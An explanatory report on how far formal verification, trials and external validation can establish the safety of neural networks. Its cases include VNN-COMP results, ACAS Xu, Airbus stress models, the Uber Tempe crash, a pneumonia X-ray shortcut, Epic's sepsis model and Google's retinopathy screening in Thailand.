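Most of the image properties are about tiny changes. One group of problems concerns a robot's camera that moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, points out that camera images in practice contain rain, fog and objects that people have altered. Such conditions are hard to describe as a set X, because nobody has a formula for which pixel values count as a foggy runway. The workshop's participants also found that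 verification still has serious problems with scale.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this can reduce accuracy. One group of competition problems uses networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, classified 83.5% of the test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was right and would stay right under any such change. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 (about 3% of the full range), classified 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

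### Attacks and proofs on the same network

When complete proofs would take too long to run for every case, engineers need to know how much the faster methods miss. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) compared three methods at Airbus in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*. Their networks were research prototypes that predict 81 stresses in an aircraft's structure from 216 loads, intended to replace simulations that are too slow to run for every aircraft. Such predictions could let an airline plan maintenance around each aircraft's history, whereas current programmes assume the worst case for the whole fleet.

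The property was that changing each load by up to 5% should not change any predicted stress by more than 5%. For stresses of up to 10 units, the limit was 1 unit. The engineers checked this property around 1,000 test points that resembled the training data.

Airbus had previously checked stability by trying random changes around each point. In this study the engineers first used an attack, which uses the slope of the network's output to push a prediction towards its limit. An attack can find a violation but cannot prove that none exists. They then used linear bounds, which can prove stability but cannot show that a point is unstable, and finally a complete verifier.

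On a network trained for only two passes through its data, the attack found violations at 442 of 1,000 points in 10.7 seconds. The linear bounds proved 554 points stable in 3.3 seconds. The complete verifier took 267 seconds to settle all 1,000 points, finding 558 stable and 442 unstable. Running the methods in sequence, each on the points the previous ones had left open, gave the same answers in 16.6 seconds and left only four points for the complete verifier. On a network trained for 500 passes, the complete verifier took 1,091 seconds alone, and the sequence took 320.

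In both networks, the complete verifier found no violation that the attack had missed. That is a good result for trials, at least those that search for failures instead of sampling at random. But the engineers needed the proofs to know that the attack had missed nothing, and they expect counterexamples to become harder to find as they make the networks more stable.

Longer training, which normally improves accuracy, did not make the predictions more stable. The attack succeeded at 44.2% of points on the first network and 44.8% on the second. A developer who looked only at the average error could easily have missed this instability.

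Each of these proofs covers one test point and its surroundings, and the 1,000 regions together make up a tiny part of the possible combinations of 216 loads. To conclude that about 56% of predictions in service will be stable, one must assume, as in a trial on held-out data, that the sample resembles the loads aircraft meet. The ACAS Xu proofs depend less on this assumption, because the researchers chose the regions used as sets X from the geometry of an encounter rather than from recorded cases.

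### Bugs and rounding

The argument for relying on a proof has several premises besides the proof itself. The verifier must be free of serious bugs. The installed network must compute the same function that the verifier analysed, and the inputs it meets in service must lie in X. Outputs in Y must also be enough to keep the whole system safe. (Whether anyone can write down the right Y is a separate problem, which the 35 counterexamples that turned out to be acceptable already suggest.)

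Bugs in verifiers are common enough that the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, compared with the 10 it awards for a right one. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. A new tool called Agate had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

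When a tool wrongly reports a violation, the competition organisers can easily catch the error by running the network on the counterexample. A false proof is harder to catch, so some competition problems have answers that the organisers know in advance. Some of these problems use networks made from logic puzzles, much like the ones in the hardness proof.

A more general remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it. Such proofs can be very long. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a way to remove unnecessary steps. This shortened proofs by 37% to 82% and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to verification time. VNN-COMP's organisers would eventually like to require checkable proofs from every tool.

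Even a verifier without bugs can prove something false about the installed network if it treats numbers as exact. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. Consider a network that computes

y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

for x between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic y equals x, so a verifier can prove that y is always within 0.01 of x. But in the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart. The computer rounds x + 100,000,000 back to 100,000,000 and returns y = 0 for every x. At x = 1 the error is 1, a hundred times the proved limit.

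Training is unlikely to produce such extreme weights, but ordinary networks add up thousands of rounded products, and verifiers round too. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed and therefore couldn't guarantee soundness. They measured the accumulated error at intervals and recalculated when it exceeded one millionth. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited such errors in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021). They found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's claims of robustness for a network already trained in the usual way. They also designed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

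Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported the same problem in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, where rounding made some counterexamples violate a property on one type of hardware but not on another. The organisers scored the results twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed violating the property by up to a millionth. The looser scoring raised the number of answers counted as wrong from 7 to 58, excluding one tool that relies on sampling and doesn't claim to be sound. Some of those tools may have been right about the exact property, since loosening a property can turn a true statement into a false one. For 2026 the organisers decided that a near miss would earn points but could not count against another tool's proof.

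The best solution to the rounding problem is sound arithmetic, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and also allows for rounding in the network itself. In the example above, it would allow for an error of up to 4 when the computer stores x + 100,000,000, so it would correctly fail to prove the 0.01 limit. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say it handles floating-point arithmetic soundly on ordinary processors. However, the fastest verification runs on graphics processors.

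An easier precaution is to look for properties that hold with a wide margin. The hand proof showed that y is at most 1, while the property allowed values up to 1.5. Rounding error in a network with two nodes and inputs between 0 and 1 is far smaller than that margin of 0.5.

### From one piece of advice to a whole flight

The ACAS Xu properties concern one piece of advice at a time, but an aircraft can collide after a series of individually acceptable instructions. Suppose a verifier has proved that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and directly ahead. The network could still alternate between advising weak left and weak right turns every second. Weak turns change the heading by 1.5 degrees per second, so each pair of turns cancels out and the aircraft keeps flying towards the intruder.

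Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advice would prevent collisions. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They analysed the closed loop, in which the aircraft follows the network's advice and its new position becomes the network's next input. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice instantly and an intruder that flew in a straight line, all of which favoured the system. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find which cells could lead there. When this failed to prove the system safe, they made the cells smaller, until they found encounters in which following the original networks' advice led to a collision. This doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, which did not cover a whole flight.

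Closed-loop verification can also run forwards. The verifier starts with a box containing all the initial positions, headings and speeds under study. It bounds the network's outputs over that box, calculates a new box that contains every state the aircraft could reach a moment later, and repeats. If no box includes a collision, the aircraft is safe for the period the boxes cover. But each box usually includes some states that the aircraft can't reach, for the same reason that interval arithmetic gave 2 where the true maximum was 1. The next box starts from those unreachable states as well, so the excess can grow until the boxes include collisions that could never happen. If a box is large enough to include two different pieces of advice, the verifier also has to follow both.

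A separate competition covers these problems, on a much smaller scale than VNN-COMP. In its 2026 round, four tools worked on 12 benchmark problems, including networks that act as controllers (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

Another approach is to build the physics into the network, so that an ordinary verifier can analyse both together. VNN-COMP includes 80 such problems about whether a controller keeps a quadrotor drone stable. They use a network with only 275 parameters, and its physics is a small network that researchers trained to imitate the drone's motion in two dimensions. A proof applies to a real drone only as far as that imitation is accurate, and checking the accuracy requires flying the drone and comparing its motion with the imitation.

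## Whether the requirement can be written down

To prove anything about a network, engineers must first write down the permitted inputs and the acceptable outputs. They could do this for the drone and the collision-avoidance networks with angles, speeds and distances, but nobody knows how to do it for a network that detects pedestrians in camera images.

The main argument against relying on proof is that a proof shows only that a system meets its specification, and engineers mostly turn to learning for tasks that nobody can specify. Proofs about learned systems therefore cover properties that somebody managed to write down as substitutes for what people want from the system.

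Recognising a pedestrian is the standard example of a task whose requirement is hard to write down. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that engineers fully specify each component and then check it against the specification. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki followed earlier work by Spanfelner and others in arguing that tasks like this may be "inherently unspecifiable", because rules only partly capture everyday human categories and people also need examples. A training set supplies examples, but it is always incomplete, so it cannot replace the missing specification.

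### How far the argument holds

Even a good specification can be translated incorrectly for the verifier. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, call this the embedding gap. Software often rescales an image before the network receives it, but the verifier analyses only the network. Suppose the software divides every pixel value by 0.25. A change of 0.01 in the camera image then reaches the network as a change of 0.04. An engineer who enters 0.01 into the verifier has proved the property for only a quarter of the intended change.

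The claim that people use learning where they have no specification has clear exceptions. The ACAS Xu networks approximate a table and Airbus's stress networks approximate a simulation, so engineers already had a reference for the right answers. The claim holds much better for perception. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that specifying a perception task by hand in terms of its inputs is no easier than programming a solution.

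A specification can be useful even if it is incomplete. Nobody can fully define good driving, but a car can still be required not to hit people. How much the lack of a complete specification matters therefore depends on how good the partial ones are.

### An unchanged label near a test image

The most widely studied property, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), is local robustness. A network f is locally robust at a test image x if

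f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is usually the largest change in any one pixel. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), ε = 0.01 lets every pixel change by up to 0.01 at once. Alberti and colleagues attribute the property's popularity to its convenience. It still makes sense for images and text, where specifying the task itself is often impractical or impossible.

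A proof of local robustness rules out some real failures, such as a wrong answer caused by faint sensor noise or by an attacker who alters each pixel slightly. But a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust, so the proof is useful only where the answer at x is right. The proof also doesn't cover harmless changes that are large when measured pixel by pixel. If a crisp white digit on a black background moves one pixel to the right, some pixels go from 0 to 1, the greatest distance possible, though people still read the same digit.

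New images usually fall outside the proved regions too. Geng and colleagues found that in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, neighbourhoods of the training images covered none of the test images. For one training image, a change of 0.2 was enough to make the network answer wrongly, so any provable region around it had to be smaller than that. A test image that had this as its closest training example was much further away. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls this use of data as a specification "simple but extremely overfitted".

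Geng and colleagues proposed describing each digit by the network's behaviour instead. For each digit, they recorded which nodes were active, and which inactive, for nearly all its training images. They proved that any input producing that pattern gets that digit's label. The patterns covered up to 84% of the test images. The loosest pattern for zero fitted 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set, but also 20 images of other digits. A stricter one fitted only one image of another digit but missed about a fifth of the zeros.

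A description taken from the network may also reproduce the network's mistakes. One test image labelled 7 fitted the verified pattern for 1. Geng and colleagues treated this as a sign that the data are imperfect. They may be right, but the proof cannot show whether the label or the network is wrong.

Researchers have also tried to extend robustness beyond the test images. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) deals with global robustness, which compares the network's outputs on pairs of inputs. A simple version fails for any useful classifier, because a network that gives two different answers has a border between them, and two almost identical inputs on either side of it get different labels. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) mentions a version that allows this near the border, but someone still has to judge whether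 the border is in the right place.

### When the label ought to change

Local robustness assumes that no permitted change alters the right answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this can be false. They took an MNIST network that was guaranteed, for 87% of the test images, to give the correct label and keep it under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They then altered test images within that limit to look like other digits, and asked people what they saw.

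People changed their answer for 37% of the images when an algorithm made the alterations, and for 88% when the researchers made them by hand. The network agreed with people on 60% of the first set and 12% of the second. The guarantee was correct, but behaving as guaranteed led the network to give wrong answers.

If an image is pure black and white, rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 undoes any change smaller than 0.5. A network that begins by rounding is therefore guaranteed to give the same output after changes of 0.4 per pixel, even if they make a person see a different digit.

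A limit of 0.4 is unusually large, about 13 times the 8/255 in the CIFAR-10 example. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness to changes that large. With a limit of 0.3, people changed their answers for 21% of the automatic alterations and 26% of the handmade ones. Even networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than networks with no such training.

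No single limit on the size of a change suits every image. A pedestrian close to the camera fills thousands of pixels and one far away fills a few dozen, so a change that is trivial for the first could erase the second. A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that defining a perfect one is as hard as the original recognition task. If a measure always put two images with the same correct label closer together than two images with different labels, anyone could classify digits by keeping one example of each and finding which of the ten is nearest to a new image.

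Proofs of local robustness are therefore good evidence about noise and tampering when the limit on changes to the input is small, but weak evidence that a car will recognise the next pedestrian.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a record of how the car's software classified her.

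| Seconds before impact | What the car took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
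| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary although she was walking. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from her observed movement and only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did. The investigators concluded that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". When the system finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, as its designers intended, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

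The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

Proofs of local robustness would not have exposed the gap, because they cover slight changes to a single image, and this failure involved a person moving across several seconds of sensor data. A proof could have succeeded if the requirement mentioned only pedestrians at crosswalks. A broader requirement might have worked, such as "the car avoids anything crossing the road at walking pace, however its classification changes". A verifier or a simple simulation could have found a counterexample to that, even if the person who wrote the requirement had never thought of jaywalking. But somebody would still have had to question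 the link between an object's class and its predicted path.

A lifecycle review had a better chance of catching the problem, because people at Uber already knew about the hazard. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and their training covered this. A team doing a HAZOP on the path predictions could have asked what would happen if a pedestrian were outside a crosswalk.

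A review that strictly followed ISO 26262 might have missed the problem, since that standard is about malfunctions. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) points out that it does not cover failures that occur because a component cannot interpret its surroundings. Uber also had no corporate safety plan at the time, so the crash is poor evidence of what a thorough review would have achieved.

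More miles would not necessarily have helped. Uber's fleet had already driven the route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles if every trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop. Across all its test sites, the company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Uber's vehicle was the one that struck something in only two of them, hitting a bollard and a parked car. The problem could have been found in uneventful encounters with people crossing between junctions, but only if someone had compared where the system predicted those people would go with where they went.

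According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later ran the recordings from the crash through its September 2018 software. The company reported that the new version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it, though by the time of this test the engineers knew exactly what to look for.

### Requirements about consequences and limits

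Defenders of proof reply that a specification doesn't have to define a pedestrian. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements concern objects, distances and time rather than pixels. The requirement "Keep at least two metres from any object in the road" covers a woman pushing a bicycle whether or not she counts as a pedestrian.

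This is the best reply to the argument, but it doesn't remove the need to tell objects apart. A car that brakes hard for every plastic bag is a danger to the traffic behind it, and Uber's one-second delay was a response to false alarms. Perception can also slip back into the requirement unnoticed. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, give the example of a car that must make an emergency stop within five seconds whenever it observes a pedestrian in the road. They write it as

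G(pedestrian ⇒ F₍₀,₅₎ speed = 0),

where G means "at all times" and F₍₀,₅₎ means "at some moment in the next five seconds". If "pedestrian" refers to the system's own classification, the car in Tempe satisfied this requirement throughout, because it never classified the woman as one. If the word refers to the person in the road, the proof needs a further premise about how reliably the system detects people.

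Another reply is to specify part of the behaviour. Salay and colleagues suggest requiring that a pedestrian be less than nine feet tall. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) recommends that developers write the strongest partial specification they can and separately specify what the data must contain. Many useful partial properties are monotonicity requirements, such as that a predicted stopping distance should never get shorter as speed rises. A developer can also specify a network by comparing it with another. Alberti and colleagues show how to state that the outputs of two networks with five inputs never differ by more than 0.125, which would help someone replacing a trusted network with a smaller one.

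Such properties can expose blunders over a wide range of inputs, which local robustness cannot. They help much less with missed detections. The nine-foot rule can reject a lamp post that the network has misclassified as a person, but it cannot find a person the network has missed.

### Measuring the error and proving the rest

Peper and colleagues count the camera network's errors to supply the missing premise about perception. The network estimates the system's state, such as its position. A controller uses that estimate to choose an action, and known physics determines the next state.

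They first divide the possible states into tiles, then place the system in each tile many times and count how often each size of error occurs. A finite count leaves some uncertainty, so they turn each frequency into a range. For an error that occurs in 20 of 200 attempts, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 15%.

A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the lowest chance of success that any probabilities within these ranges could produce. The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − α, the ranges contain the true error probabilities, and if they do, the system succeeds with probability at least 1 − β.

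In one experiment, a simulated vehicle had to come within 2 units of a target at (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps, without hitting barriers at x = 12 and y = 12. It had access to its own position but only to noisy estimates of the target's. With α = 0.05, the guaranteed lower bound on the chance of success was 69% from a start at (0, 0) and 84% from (7.5, 7.5). In a later validation test under the original conditions, the system succeeded every time. A low bound may be due more to a coarse model than to a dangerous system. In a separate comparison, halving the width of the tiles raised the bound from 3.6% to 99.98%.

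The guarantee holds only while the error probabilities stay within the measured ranges. To check this in a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect data there and calculate how likely the new error probabilities are to fall within the old ranges. They do this for each tile and take the median as their confidence that the model is still valid.

The validity confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 on four new data sets from the original environment. The researchers then created ten new environments by adding a constant error of between 2.45 and 3.00 to the estimates. The success rate fell to 50.5% with the smallest error and 2.5% with the largest. The proven minimum was 58%, so the guarantee was false in all ten environments. The validity confidence was 0.0000 in each, so the check detected every failure, but it needed 1,000 runs per environment.

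These shifts were easy to detect. Peper and colleagues left out shifts between 0 and 2.45 because they could not establish whether the guarantee still held there. Those are the shifts an engineer would most need help with. They used the median because some tiles had too little data for the worst tile to be informative. But a median can stay high when the model is wrong in nearly half the tiles, and the dangerous errors may be concentrated in a few tiles.

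The model also draws a new error at every step. If a network misses an object in 10% of images and each miss is independent, it will miss the object in ten images in a row about once in ten billion times. If the misses come from fog that affects all ten images, it will miss the object in all ten about once in ten times. In Tempe, the system failed to recognise the woman for more than five seconds.

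The method is also far from ready for a real car. Peper and colleagues' other test used a camera network to locate a toy car that had to climb a hill. They report a 99.91% guarantee for starts such as one with the car already near the goal at top speed. They acknowledge that their models quickly become too large to check.

### Who judges a trial

Peper and colleagues measured the network's error against the true position, which a simulation supplied. In a trial on real roads, someone has to supply the right answers. Trials have an advantage over proofs for perception, because people can usually recognise a pedestrian without being able to define one. A trial needs only a judgement on each case, whereas a proof needs a rule that covers every case in advance.

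Labelling test data takes work, however, and *Science of Safe AI* lists this among the main problems with testing. People also disagree about labels. Tramèr and colleagues counted a digit as changed only when at least 70% of the people they asked agreed on the new label. A tester in Tempe who had to label a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or unknown object could have defended either "pedestrian" or "bicycle". The system classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the impact, which would have counted as correct if the instructions accepted that answer.

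A vague requirement also makes it hard to decide which cases a trial should include. Unless someone specifies that the test data must contain people crossing away from crosswalks, a network can get a perfect score without being tested on any such people.

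## What data from elsewhere reveals

Assessors who collect cases from elsewhere can test a system on situations that nobody thought to specify. A second hospital has different patients, scanners and habits from the one that supplied the training data. If a network has come to depend on any of the first hospital's particular features without its developers knowing, it is likely to perform worse at the second. Medicine has the fullest record of such tests, partly because hospitals often find out later which patients were ill, so researchers can compare a system's outputs with the outcome.

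### Five kinds of test

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) distinguish internal validation, such as a test on held-out data, from two kinds of external validation. Temporal validation uses new patients from the same place at a different time, and geographic validation uses patients from another place. A hospital can go further by running the system silently, on live data with its output hidden from staff, or by joining a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to care with or without the system.

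| Test | What it can newly expose | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out split | Overfitting | Any quirk that the training and test data share |
| Later data from the same site | Changes in patients, treatment and record-keeping | Lasting quirks of the site |
| Data from other sites | Dependence on one site's patients, equipment or habits | Conditions of live use |
| Silent running | Missing, late or poor-quality live data | What staff do with the output |
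| Randomised trial of outcomes | Whether patients do better when staff use the system | Other countries, equipment and staff, and later years |

This ranking is rough, and a test lower in the table doesn't make the ones above it unnecessary. For example, a hospital that runs a system silently for a year learns a lot about its own wards, but not about how the system would perform at other hospitals.

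Random splits are the easiest test to run, but they can leave very few cases for testing. Steyerberg's *Validation in prediction research* describes a model for predicting relapse in leukaemia that was trained on 44 patients and tested on ten. Three of the ten relapsed, and they were the only ones the model had placed in its high-risk group. This is weak evidence that the model works well, because a model that catches only 37% of relapses would still catch three out of three about once in 20 attempts. More patients would solve this problem but, as with the engine recordings, would not reveal a fault that comes from something the training and test data share.

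### A network that could recognise the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a fault of this kind. They used 158,323 chest X-rays, training networks on those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and keeping those from Indiana University's hospital network for an external test.

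They measured performance by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

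Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. About 91% of the pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. A program that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one will usually rank an X-ray with pneumonia above one without. Zech and colleagues found that this ranking gives an AUC of 0.861.

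Networks can easily identify which hospital an X-ray comes from. The researchers trained one to do this, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the two hospitals. It used clues such as the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, though most other parts of the image were enough on their own. When the researchers tested the pneumonia network on each hospital's X-rays separately, so that recognising the hospital was no help, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Networks trained at just one hospital did about as well on that hospital's patients.

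To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the network could use the hospital as a shortcut, which raised the AUC to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but lowered it to 0.641 in Indiana.

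All the scores came from patients who were not in the network's training data, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense. Later data from the same two hospitals would probably not have exposed the fault either, as long as the technicians kept using the same tokens.

The external result is imprecise because Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC there ran from 0.745 to 0.885. The drop from 0.931 shows how misleading the internal score was. It doesn't show that pooling the data was a mistake, because the pooled network did better in Indiana than the networks trained on data from Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or the NIH alone (0.725).

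Developers can sometimes find such shortcuts in their own data. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network for detecting hip fractures that had an AUC of 0.78 on a random test split. When researchers compared only patients who were alike in age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on factors such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. But this check works only if someone has recorded the relevant details. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's scanners came from a different manufacturer than those on the wards, and its images were stored with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

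### When the disease is rarer

Even a system that works equally well on every patient can become much less useful at a new site. Suppose a test flags 80% of the people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). At a specialist hospital, 20% of patients have the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, the test flags 160 of the 200 who are ill and 80 of the 800 who are well, so 160 of its 240 positive results, or about 67%, are correct.

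At a general clinic, only 2% of patients have the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, the network flags 16 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are well, so only 16 of its 114 positive results, or about 14%, are correct. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same as at the hospital, but staff who learned to trust its alarms there would be wrong to trust them at the clinic.

This kind of distribution shift doesn't affect the AUC, which compares ill patients with well ones regardless of how many there are of each. A clinic therefore can't learn much from the AUC alone about how often the alarms will be right. Zech and colleagues set the threshold at each hospital so that the pooled network caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. At Mount Sinai, 49% of its alarms were right, compared with 1.3% in Indiana, where 1.0% of the X-rays showed pneumonia. The network also cleared a smaller share of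 healthy patients in Indiana, but the difference in prevalence accounts for most of the gap.

A hospital can correct for prevalence fairly easily once it has counted its own cases. A change in the system's sensitivity is harder to correct for, because the hospital has to find the patients the system missed.

### A sepsis alarm already in use

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose medical record software many US hospitals use, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and tested the first version on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

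*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, after hundreds of hospitals had already installed it. The model's AUC there was 0.63. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, it raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

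The first version of the model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a risk, so complexity doesn't explain its poor performance in Michigan. Anyone with the weights could have calculated its output for any patient, but still wouldn't have known how badly it would do there.

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from different definitions of a correct prediction, as Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis by hospital billing codes and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well by that standard by detecting signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one the US government uses to judge hospitals,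 and ignored any alert that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic was not wrong in its own analysis.

A later Michigan study supported Singh's concern. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reported that the model could not tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones before they received treatment. Independent testers were useful here because they chose their own definition of success as well as their own patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives AUCs at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

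In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The new version raised the alerts while the old one ran silently. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

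Some of that improvement may come from the study's design. The researchers identified sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition, which partly depends on whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) notes that Epic's second version had the advantage of being trained on Sepsis-3 labels, unlike the first. Live alerts could also have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that made a patient count as a sepsis case. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, but found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the switch, so the effect was probably small. They also had to exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

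The sites differed so much that one hospital's settings would not have suited another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, but only 20% of its alerts were right. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUC of 0.85, but 26% of its alerts were right because sepsis was more than three times as common there as at MetroHealth.

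According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### An accurate network in a dark room

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, passed its external test but later had problems in use. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The researchers excluded images too poor to grade.

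Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, at 11 Thai clinics that were trying out a system for screening patients from photographs. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The software also sent each image over the internet for analysis, and slow connections held up the queue. One nurse complained of screening only ten patients in two hours.

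None of this would have reduced the system's measured accuracy, because a rejected image does not count as a wrong answer. Silent running would have revealed the rejections and the slow connections, but not the missed work and wasted journeys. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed its procedure as a result, with eye specialists reviewing the rejected images alongside the patients' records so that only patients who needed a referral got one.

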